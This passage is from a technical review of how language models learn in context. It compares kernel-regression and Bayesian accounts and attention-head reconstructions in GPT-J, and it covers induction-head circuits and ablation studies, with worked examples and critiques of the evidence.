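The proof shows that the Bayesian prediction and the kernel vote approach the same target, the correct label probabilities for the true task $\theta^*$:

1. Each demonstration is on average more probable under the true task than under its rivals. As demonstrations accumulate, the Bayesian predictor becomes almost certain of the true task and answers accordingly.
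2. Within a task, the label probabilities are a linear function of $T_x$. An average of many labels, weighted by the kernel, recovers that function.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the largest difference between the two predictions for any label is

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} \ln \tfrac{4m}{\delta}}\right) + \eta^2 \epsilon_\theta$$

where $m$ is the number of possible labels. The square root shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, though slowly. In the proof it appears as $\sqrt{\ln(4m/\delta)/2n}$. For two labels and 95 per cent confidence, this is 0.40 with 16 demonstrations, which is almost no guarantee for a probability. Lowering it to 0.05 takes about 1,000.

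The term $\eta^2 \epsilon_\theta$ does not shrink as demonstrations are added, because the kernel uses the covariance of the pretraining text when it should use that of the task's own inputs. $\epsilon_\theta$ measures the mismatch between the two covariances, and $\eta$ bounds the length of the vectors. Han and colleagues assume that the mismatch is too small to change which answer scores highest.

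The theorem is weaker evidence about mechanism than it may seem. Any method that eventually learns the task will approach the same correct probabilities, so agreement in the limit doesn't single out kernel regression. The theorem is also about Bayesian inference, and Han and colleagues connect it to transformers only by a loose analogy between the kernel and attention. They support the analogy by arguing that exact inference over the whole prompt needs a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the number of demonstrations, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Kernel regression needs just one attention layer, once earlier layers have represented each input.

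### Rebuilding GPT-J's answers

To see whether a real model works like this, Han and colleagues examined GPT-J on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For each test sentence, they sampled a prompt and recorded every head's attention to each earlier token when the model was about to answer. Most of the attention was on the last few tokens of the test sentence and the first few tokens of the prompt, but some was clearly concentrated on the demonstrations' labels, as the account predicts.

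They then turned each head into a voter. Let $a_i$ be the largest attention weight that the head places on any token of demonstration $i$. The rebuilt answer is the label with the greatest total:

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_y \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

This calculation takes only the attention weights from the model. Using the best head, in layer 17, it matched GPT-J's answer for 89.2 per cent of the test sentences and the true label for 86.4 per cent. GPT-J's own accuracy was 89.6 per cent. The other heads that did well were also in roughly layers 16 to 21.

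A kernel should also give more weight to demonstrations that are similar to the test input. Han and colleagues ran the model on each input alone and called two inputs similar if the model predicted similar next tokens for both. The correlation between this similarity and attention was not high, but it was strongest in mostly the same heads whose attention weights rebuilt the answers well.

Linear probes trained on each head's value vectors near the labels recovered the demonstration's label, and probes trained on the key vectors recovered what the model would have predicted from that demonstration's input alone. The result for values is unsurprising, since a vector at the word "positive" should encode that word. The result for keys is more interesting because it shows that information about the input is available where it would be needed to weight each label's vote. Neither result shows that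 the model uses this information.

On other tasks the match was weaker. The preprint lists these agreement rates, in per cent:

| Task | Best head for that task | One head for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 83.6 | 71.4 |
| Hateful tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 |
| Ironic tweets | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 62.8 | 62.2 |

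Some of the preprint's figures are inconsistent. According to its caption, the table reports agreement with the model's answers, but the text gives 86.4 per cent as the agreement with the true labels on SST-2. The table's rows for hateful and offensive tweets are identical, and in a second table, which lists accuracies, the votes of the chosen heads also score the same on both tasks. This suggests a copying error. GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 is 89.6 per cent in the text but 80.5 per cent in the second table.

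The figures for MNLI are worse. In the second table, the best head's vote is 97.4 per cent accurate on a three-way task where GPT-J itself scored 38.3 per cent. If both tables describe the same head and questions, the vote and the model could both be right on at most 38.3 per cent of questions and both wrong on at most 2.6 per cent, so they could agree on at most 40.9 per cent. The reported agreement is 62.8 per cent. The film-review results may well be roughly right, but the other rows are too uncertain to support much of the argument.

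### Choosing the best of 448 heads

The 89.2 per cent is the score of the best of GPT-J's 448 heads, and with that many heads, some would score well by luck. Such experiments usually test on 872 SST-2 sentences. If all 448 heads guessed independently on a two-way task of that size, the best would be expected to reach about 55 per cent, or about 65 per cent with only 100 sentences. Luck therefore cannot account for the SST-2 result, though it can add a few points to it.

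Choosing a separate head for each task raises the average agreement in the table from 71.3 per cent, with a single head, to 76.6 per cent. Even the single head was chosen on the same tasks it was scored on, which gave it an advantage. A cleaner test would choose the head on one half of the data and score it on the other.

The best head should also be compared with a plain majority vote, which weights every demonstration equally and so gives the same answer whatever the test sentence is. The two labels are about equally common in SST-2, so this vote would match the true label about half the time. It would match GPT-J's answer only about 60 per cent of the time even if all of GPT-J's errors, 10.4 per cent of its answers, favoured the more common label in the prompt. The best head's 89.2 per cent is far higher, so its weights must contain information about the test sentence.

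On the tweet tasks, however, a high agreement rate could reflect a preference for common labels, with no measurement of similarity. GPT-J's accuracy on these tasks was between 51.9 and 54.2 per cent, and a model that can't do a task often gives nearly every input the same label. If GPT-J gave the prompt's majority label three times out of four, a majority vote would agree with GPT-J 75 per cent of the time, which is about what the best heads achieved.

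Even the SST-2 result doesn't show that the head's vote causes the model's answer. By layer 17, the vector at the last position may already favour "positive", and a query computed from it could match the label "positive" more strongly than "negative". The head's vote would then agree with the model's answer because earlier layers had formed that answer. The link between attention and similar predictions fits this explanation too. To tell which explanation is right, we would have to disable the head and see whether the answer changes, but all the measurements in this experiment are observational.

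The rebuilt prediction also leaves out how much attention the demonstrations receive in total. Two heads that divide their attention among the demonstrations in the same proportions get the same rebuilt prediction, even if one places 5 per cent of its attention on the demonstrations and the other places 95 per cent. Their effects on the model's output could be very different.

### Attention weight is not causal influence

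Suppose the kernel account is exactly right, so the model's prediction is $\hat y = \sum_i w_i y_i$, where the $w_i$ are its attention weights. Even then, a demonstration's weight alone would not be enough to predict what happens when we remove it.

Without demonstration $i$, the rest of the sum is $\hat y - w_i y_i$, and the remaining weights add up to $1 - w_i$. Dividing by this total, so that they sum to 1 again, gives the new prediction:

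$$\hat y_{-i} = \frac{\hat y - w_i y_i}{1 - w_i}$$

The leave-one-out effect is therefore

$$\hat y - \hat y_{-i} = \frac{w_i\,(y_i - \hat y)}{1 - w_i}$$

The weight appears in the formula, but so does the difference between the demonstration's label and the prediction. For the three film reviews, with $\hat y = 0.6$, the results are:

| Review | Label | Weight | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out effect |
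|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.857 | −0.257 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.667 | −0.067 |

B has half the attention weight of A but less than half the effect, and B's effect has the opposite sign. Attention weights in this model are never negative, so they can't show that B and C lower the prediction.

Changing one label can change the ranking. If B is favourable too, the labels are 1, 1 and 0, and $\hat y$ is 0.9. Removing B now lowers the prediction by only 0.043, while removing C raises it by 0.1. C has a third of B's weight but more than twice its influence, because C is the only unfavourable review. If all three reviews were favourable, removing any one would not change the prediction, since the remaining labels would still average 1.

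If we change a demonstration's label from 0 to 1 and keep all the weights fixed, the prediction rises by exactly $w_i$, so the weight does measure the effect of this intervention. In a transformer, however, the key at the label position depends on the label token, so a new label can also change the weights. An attention weight would then measure only part of the effect.

Removing text from a real prompt also differs from the formula, because only some of the freed attention goes to the other demonstrations. Some also goes to the test input and to the first tokens of the prompt, which already receive a lot of attention.

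### Small transformers trained on the task

The best evidence that attention can learn kernel regression comes from small models trained from scratch. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar et al., 2024) analyses a single softmax attention head. For each task, the prompt contains noisy samples of an unknown function's outputs, and the head has to predict the output at a new point. In this set-up, the prediction is exactly a similarity-weighted average of the sampled outputs.

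Training adjusts the bandwidth, which determines how quickly weight falls off with distance. In the film reviews, doubling the three matching scores squares the similarities, from 6, 3 and 1 to 36, 9 and 1. The weights become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.78. If all the scores are zero, each review has a weight of one third and the prediction is a plain average.

A narrow window uses only nearby points, so it follows a fast-changing function closely but averages out less noise. A wide window does the opposite. Collins and colleagues proved that the best head has a narrower window when the training functions change faster, as measured by the largest slope between any two points, and a wider one when the labels are noisier. Equal weights are best for constant functions, while only the nearest point is useful for functions that change very fast. The window suits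 the functions seen in training, so predictions get worse on new functions that change at a different rate.

A linear attention head, which omits the exponential and the normalisation, cannot adjust its window in this way, because doubling its matching scores doubles every weight and leaves their proportions unchanged. Researchers have studied linear attention closely because its output is the same as that of a model trained by gradient descent on the demonstrations.

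Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, derive this equivalence for classification. Take a linear classifier with a weight vector for each of $C$ classes, all starting at zero, so that every class has probability $1/C$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, on the usual cross-entropy loss, changes the weight matrix to

$$W = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n x_i \left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\right)^\top$$

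where $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a test input $x$, the class scores are $W^\top x$. The $1/C$ part shifts all the scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels such shifts, so what matters is

$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$$

This is a sum of labels weighted by dot products, which a linear attention head can compute directly. The head's output equals that of a separate classifier after one training step, although no weight inside the transformer changes.

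If we replace the dot product with a kernel $K(x_i, x)$, the same sum describes one step of kernel gradient descent, which can fit curved boundaries between classes. Softmax attention corresponds to a kernel that decays with squared distance, provided that all input vectors have the same length. The softmax denominator acts as a learning rate that depends on the prompt and is smaller when many demonstrations lie close to the test input. The class scores are $c \sum_i w_i y_i$, where $c$ is a constant and the $w_i$ are softmax weights. So a single step of kernel gradient descent from zero gives the same weighted sum of labels as kernel regression, up to the constant $c$.

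These derivations show what attention can compute. Dragutinović and colleagues studied what it learns by training one-layer, single-head models on an artificial classification task. Each prompt has its own hidden set of reference points, and an input belongs to the class of the nearest one. Every class has the same number of demonstrations, so a model can't succeed by choosing the most common label. Han and colleagues' results on tweets don't rule out that strategy.

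The trained linear and softmax heads both made predictions close to those of the corresponding gradient steps. On harder versions of the task, softmax attention did better than linear attention, but only with both the right kernel and the adaptive learning rate.

Training can also adapt the kernel to the features of the input that affect the output. If an output depends on a patient's age but not height, two patients of the same age should count as similar however much their heights differ. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on functions that depend on only a few directions of the input. The final layer's attention scores correlated strongly with the ideal kernel, which depends only on differences in those directions. The query and key matrices had thus learned a similarity measure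 suited to a family of tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* likewise reports a high correlation between learned attention scores and a Gaussian kernel for smooth functions on curved surfaces.

The ideal kernel is not always a measure of similarity. For ordinary linear regression, Shen and colleagues give the weight of demonstration $i$ for a query $x$ as $x^\top (X^\top X)^\dagger x_i$, where $X$ contains all the demonstrations' inputs and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. If the demonstrations map 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, and the query is 3, the weights are $3 \times 1/5 = 0.6$ and $3 \times 2/5 = 1.2$, and the prediction is $0.6 \times 2 + 1.2 \times 4 = 6$. A weighted average of 2 and 4 cannot exceed 4. Each weight also depends on every input in the prompt, so adding one demonstration changes the contributions of the others.

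All these models are far simpler than GPT-J. In both Collins's and Dragutinović's work, each demonstration is one token that contains the input and label side by side, and the models are trained only to solve such prompts. The results make it plausible that a head in a language model could learn kernel regression, but they don't show that language models rely on it.

### Language models and Gaussian processes

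One way to test large models is to compare their predictions with those of a statistical method, without looking at attention at all. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that states how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree. After some demonstrations, its prediction for a new input is

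$$\hat y = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

where $k_*$ holds the similarities between the new input and the demonstrations, $K$ the similarities among the demonstrations themselves, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap. If a demonstration appears twice and there is little noise, each copy gets about half the weight, whereas plain kernel regression would count it twice.

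Akata and colleagues generated functions from known Gaussian processes, some smooth and some rough, with one to four input variables. They gave Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 demonstrations and asked for the next output. With more demonstrations, the models' errors generally approached those of a Gaussian process fitted to the same data. The models' errors were also well below the error expected from copying the output of the nearest demonstration. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

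The nearest neighbour is a weak baseline in this experiment because the noise had the same variance as the functions, 0.001. Copying the nearest demonstration's output adds that demonstration's noise to the noise in the new output, so the squared error averages at least 0.002. A predictor that ignored the inputs and always gave the functions' long-run average would do no worse, with an average squared error of 0.002.

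The models' errors approached those of the Gaussian process, which is better evidence, at least for smooth functions, where knowing the inputs helps a lot. With a few demonstrations of fast-varying functions, the models had lower errors than the Gaussian process. No method can have a lower average error than a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, so either this was chance or the fitted process was not quite optimal.

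Akata and colleagues also tested which kernel best describes the models' predictions by calculating how probable each prediction would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. Rough kernels, which describe functions whose outputs change abruptly, gave the highest probabilities. But rough kernels spread their probability over a wider range, which favours them for almost any set of predictions. Even predictions made by a smooth Gaussian process had a higher probability under a rough one. After a correction for this, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the models better, though the preference for short length scales remained. With a short length scale, only nearby demonstrations carry much information about the new output, as with a narrow window in Collins and colleagues' work. Fine-tuning on smooth functions moved the models' predictions towards smoother kernels.

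These output comparisons cannot identify which heads were responsible or which demonstrations the model used, because different internal procedures could produce equally good predictions.

### Random labels and order

The kernel account explains some of the effects of changing a prompt. Demonstrations similar to the query improve accuracy because they get more weight and are more likely to have the right label. Replacing the labels with random words lowers accuracy because a weighted vote over the demonstrations can only return labels that appear in the prompt. Taking the demonstration inputs from an unrelated source also lowers accuracy, because their similarity to the query becomes less meaningful.

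Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression doesn't explain two findings. The first, which they call the most mysterious, is that models are sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. The second is that models often do well when the demonstrations have random labels. In a two-way task, random labels give the weighted vote an expected value of 0.5 for every test input, so its accuracy should fall to about chance. The models that Min and colleagues tested did much better than chance.

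Random labels also break the theorem's assumption that the demonstrations' labels come from the task. A Bayesian predictor could still infer the task from the film reviews and sentiment words and answer from what it learned in training, but a kernel vote has no such knowledge. Under the theorem, the two predictions come together when labels are correct. With random labels they can be far apart, and the models' behaviour is closer to the Bayesian prediction. Han and colleagues suggest that language models also use implicit reasoning and linguistic cues in the prompt, and that a full explanation must combine these with the vote.

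## Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier match

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found induction heads in small transformers in 2021, worked out how they operate, and then asked how much of in-context learning they could explain. Kernel regression, by contrast, was a statistical formula before researchers looked for it in language models.

### The two-step circuit

An induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B. Suppose the text so far is "Italy 7 France 4 Italy". Two attention heads in different layers combine to predict "7":

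1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward. The vector at "7" now records that "Italy" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Italy" matches its query against keys that describe each position's preceding token. The best match is at "7", so the head reads the value vector there and raises the logit of "7".

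*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because the vectors at "7" and at the second "Italy" initially share no information. The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so it works on sequences that never occurred in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens that repeat. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match, which they call prefix matching, and its output must raise that token's logit, which they call copying. For $s$ random tokens followed by a repeat of the same tokens, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the prefix-matching score of a head as

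$$\frac{1}{s-1} \sum_{i=1}^{s-1} \alpha_{s+i,\; i+1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight. In the sequence A B C A B, the score averages the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to C. A score of 1 means that all the attention goes where induction requires. The score is purely observational. It describes attention on artificial text and doesn't show whether the model relies on the head when it answers a real prompt.

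### What the circuit predicts about influence

The earlier prompt contains the pairs "France → 4", "Italy → 7" and "Japan → 2", followed by "Italy →". Its last token is an arrow that matches three earlier arrows, so a head that matches only the current token would divide its attention equally among "4", "7" and "2". To single out "7", a head must match the last two tokens, "Italy →", so the key at "7" must contain information about both tokens before it. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows for matches on several recent tokens.

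With such a head, the answer should depend mostly on one demonstration. Removing "Italy → 7" should remove the answer, changing the 7 to a 9 should change the answer to 9, and removing "France → 4" should make almost no difference. If the prompt contained "Italy → 7" twice, removing one copy should make little difference, because the other would still match.

The circuit also implies that the prediction depends on both "Italy" and "7" in the demonstration. The induction head attends to "7", but it finds "7" only because an earlier head copied "Italy" to that position. Replacing "Italy" with "Spain" in the demonstration would therefore break the match, but attention weights at the last position would not show this dependence, because the induction head places no attention on "Italy".

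Zhao and colleagues found that models mostly repeat a wrong label attached to the test input, but only on tasks the models did not recognise. The finding fits these predictions.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. They studied 34 transformers with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters, saving copies of each during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token.

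In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. An advantage of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such rise.

Individual predictions changed as expected from the induction circuit. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

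Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest one themselves: models may learn in this window to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that each key contains some of the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(a))\, k_{j-1}$$

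where $\sigma(a)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models now acquired the ability to use context, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains what such an experiment adds. Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the finished model needs it, but not that the formation of the circuit produced the ability. Smeared keys may also help other computations that depend on neighbouring tokens, however, so the result isn't specific to induction.

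The strongest evidence came from ablations, in which Olsson and colleagues disabled heads one at a time in small models. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that induction heads account for most of it only suggestive, because attention heads and MLPs can interact. They had no ablations for their large models, and the evidence there was mainly correlational.

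### Later tokens and few-shot accuracy

Predicting the 500th token better than the 50th is different from performing a task from demonstrations. After the jump, the advantage was about 0.4 nats in both two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model, although large models are much better at learning tasks from a prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their lead over small ones within the first ten tokens, which this measure excludes.

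To separate copying from few-shot learning, Şahin and colleagues trained one 1-billion-parameter model normally and another with a loss that left out any token completing a two-token sequence already seen in the text. This removed 31.7 per cent of tokens from the loss. After 5,000 training steps, the normal model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the modified model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect (93.5 per cent).

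The modified model nevertheless kept its few-shot ability on 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming capitals. At the end of training, it averaged 19.5 per cent accuracy, against 20.6 for the normal model. When no demonstration had the same answer as the test input, the modified model did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. Yet Olsson and colleagues' measure never jumped in the modified model and appeared to get worse during training, so the measure mainly tracks copying. Both models were weak, and the main comparison used one training run of each, but the result makes it unlikely that a task like naming capitals depends on first learning to copy well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task itself.

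### Ablating induction heads in few-shot tasks

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that disabling one head can be misleading. They trained a two-layer model on prompts that showed two handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a character from one of the two classes. The model labelled this last character correctly in 99.99 per cent of cases. All eight heads in its second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent.

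Disabling the strongest head lowered accuracy only to about 98 per cent, and disabling the other seven instead gave about the same result. The heads' contributions add up, but either the strongest head alone or the other seven together are nearly enough, as with two interchangeable demonstrations.

Redundancy may also partly explain why disabling the top induction head affects some small language models more than others. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), disabling it significantly impaired copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage, so copying depended on MLPs as well as attention heads.

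In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled groups of heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads) with averages from ordinary text. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

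One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. Another was to label pairs of words by category, such as a fruit and an animal or a piece of furniture and a profession. With ten demonstrations, accuracy in per cent was:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% disabled | Random 1% | Top 3% disabled | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
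| Llama, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so disabling 3 per cent of Llama's heads removed nearly all its ability to learn the letter pattern, while InternLM kept much of its ability on both tasks. Performance on ordinary language tasks also fell. In Llama, disabling the top 1 per cent of heads reduced the benefit of ten demonstrations by 63.8 per cent on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while disabling random heads reduced it by 11.8 per cent. On film reviews, the model did worse with demonstrations than without them.

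Literal copying explains these results less easily. In the two-category word task, Crosbie and Shutova never used a demonstration that shared a word in the same role with the test input, so the model could not label "mango shark" by copying the label of "mango monkey". The contributing heads must have either done something more abstract than matching a repeated word or carried label information that other components selected.

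Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would require. On the letter task, blocking this attention in the top 1 per cent of heads lowered Llama's accuracy to 65.3 per cent and InternLM's to 72.1 per cent, close to the effect of disabling the heads. But every label in these prompts follows a colon, and the test input also ends in one, so the block stopped the final colon from attending to any of the labels. The result shows that these heads help carry labels to the answer, but not that they choose among labels by matching inputs.

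The largest effects come from sequences designed to require copying. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) arranged random tokens into recurring chunks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" depends on the chunk, so a model can't just copy whatever followed "c" before. All the Qwen2.5 models they tested learned to predict these sequences. Zeroing the outputs of all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance and severely impaired the 3-billion-parameter model. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. This is strong evidence that induction heads are necessary for learning repeated patterns, though Saanum and colleagues caution that the finding may not extend to tasks that require an abstract rule.

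### Having induction heads and depending on them

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added copying exercises to the training data to test whether stronger induction heads also matter more to a model. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They trained models of three sizes, using the same amount of computation for every version of a given size, and phased out the exercises during training.

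They then disabled the strongest induction heads, the top 2 per cent in each layer, and measured the change in accuracy on a set of few-shot tasks. The table shows the relative change in per cent, with the effect of disabling random heads in brackets:

| Parameters | Natural text only | With copying exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 (+17.0) | −4.9 (+7.3) |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 (−4.2) | −10.3 (+3.8) |
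| 1 billion | −19.5 (−4.0) | −14.5 (−2.6) |

At the two smaller sizes, the copying exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but the models depended less on the strongest of these heads. The exercises also did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text was clearly better on the few-shot tasks.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Sabry and Belz state that the exercises reliably increased induction activity, but at 1 billion parameters, the model trained on exercises had only six heads with positive scores, compared with twelve in the natural-text model. At the smallest size, disabling random heads raised accuracy by 17 per cent, so the measurements there are noisy. Disabling the top induction heads reduced accuracy in every model. The models trained on exercises lost less, but they may still have used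 induction through backup heads that the exercises created, as Sabry and Belz suggest.

How a model is built also affects how much it depends on induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one that gained depth during training by duplicating its layers, and another that runs some layers twice. Disabling induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the latter two models than in the ordinary one. An ablation result from one model is therefore a poor guide to how much another relies on the same mechanism.

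### Partial matches as a kernel

Induction and kernel regression look like different explanations, but in simple cases they are the same calculation. Let $c$ be the last $k$ tokens of the prompt, and compare it with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position, $c_s$. An induction head that accepts only exact matches uses the kernel

$$K(c, c_s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_s = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

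Using this in the kernel regression formula gives each possible next token a probability equal to its share of the matches. If "7" followed "Italy →" twice and "9" followed it once, "7" has a probability of two thirds. If there is no match, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no prediction.

Real attention is softer. As *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) notes, softmax leaves some weight on positions that don't match. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what a two-layer induction circuit then computes. Each position $s$ gets the weight

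$$w_s \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, [\,x_{s-r} = x_{T-r+1}\,] \Big)$$

Here $T$ is the last position, and the bracket is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. A match on the most recent token adds $\beta_1$ to the sum, a match on the token before it adds $\beta_2$, and so on. Because the sum is inside an exponential, each matching token multiplies the weight.

The number prompt has one exact match for "Italy →" and two partial matches, which share only the arrow. If we set both $\beta$ values to 2 and again ignore line breaks, the weights are:

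| Next token | Two tokens before it | Tokens matched | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Italy → | 2 | $e^4 = 54.6$ | 0.72 |
| 4 | France → | 1 | $e^2 = 7.4$ | 0.10 |
| 2 | Japan → | 1 | $e^2 = 7.4$ | 0.10 |
| Six other positions | No match | 0 | 1 each | 0.08 in total |

Removing "Italy → 7" lowers the probability of "7" from 0.72 to zero, as expected from induction. Removing "France → 4" raises it to 0.83, because this eliminates a competing answer. So the demonstrations that don't match have small negative effects, like the reviews that counted against the prediction in the kernel example.

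A larger $\beta$ makes the matching stricter. At $\beta = 5$, "7" gets a probability of 0.99, and the head behaves almost like an exact matcher. At $\beta = 0$, all nine positions count equally, and "7" gets 0.11.

The parameter $\beta$ sets the bandwidth of a kernel. If we represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, the squared distance $d^2$ between two contexts is twice the number of positions where their tokens differ. The weight is then proportional to $\exp(-\beta d^2 / 2)$, which is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. This agrees with the general result in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) that the bandwidth is the square root of the softmax temperature. An exact-match induction head is the limit of this kernel regression as the bandwidth goes to zero.

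D'Angelo and colleagues checked that training produces this circuit. They trained transformers on sequences drawn from five possible tokens, where the probabilities for each token depended on the two before it. On short sequences, exact matching predicted poorly because few contexts had occurred before. Softer matching came close to the best possible prediction, and the transformers learned to do it. Their first-layer heads copied the tokens one and two places back, and the second layer spread its attention over exact and partial matches.

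The models could also attend to a special token at the start of the sequence. Doing so added a fixed amount of probability to every possible answer, so they could still make a cautious prediction when nothing matched.

When contexts with the same most recent token tended to have similar continuations, the trained models gave that token more weight than the older one. This weighting could be a disadvantage in a few-shot prompt, where the most recent token is often a separator that every demonstration shares. With $\beta_1 = 3$ for the arrow and $\beta_2 = 1$ for the country, the exact match still has a weight of 54.6, but the weight of each partial match rises to 20.1, and the probability of "7" falls from 0.72 to 0.54.

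### Where the equivalence stops

Matching nearby tokens isn't enough for most few-shot tasks. If every film review in a prompt ends with "Sentiment:", the last two tokens before each label are identical, so a head that matches only those tokens weights every label equally and computes a majority vote. To weight the labels by similarity, the head needs keys and queries that summarise whole reviews. Olsson and colleagues found a head with this kind of ability in a 13-billion-parameter model. On lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the two words, the head directed about 65 per cent of its attention from the colons to the right category, compared with about 25 per cent if attention had been spread evenly across the four categories.

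Kernel regression also assumes that the similarity of two contexts depends only on those contexts. But Saanum and colleagues found induction heads in later layers that learned from the prompt which earlier match to use. In a text that mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, such a head attended more to "Antonio" after a reference to the Alamo. When they disabled one head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right kind of chunk. A kernel over longer contexts could still describe some of this behaviour.

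*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies sequences in which each token depends on one a fixed number of places back, but that distance differs from sequence to sequence. A three-layer model scores each possible distance by how well it fits the whole sequence so far, then reads the token at the best distance. Copying what followed an earlier match can't describe this circuit. Changing tokens elsewhere in the sequence can therefore change how much weight a given token gets, even if that token and the current one stay the same. Two-layer models without MLPs could not solve the task.

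The equivalence also requires the head to copy the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that attended to the corresponding word in another language during translation. On random text, it scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and they suspect that later layers process its output further. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that some heads copy exact tokens and others copy meaning. Without the exact-token heads, models could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate words. They also paraphrased sentences when asked to copy them, so an earlier passage can determine the meaning of these models' output without supplying its words.

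## Influence scores computed from an internal regression

If a model answers by fitting a regression to its demonstrations, we can calculate how much each demonstration contributes without removing any of them. Statisticians have used influence functions for this since the 1970s. *DETAIL* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to prompts. Its method scores every demonstration after a single run of the model, and it identified helpful and harmful demonstrations better than several slower methods. It is less clear whether this success means that language models contain such a regression.

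### Influence functions

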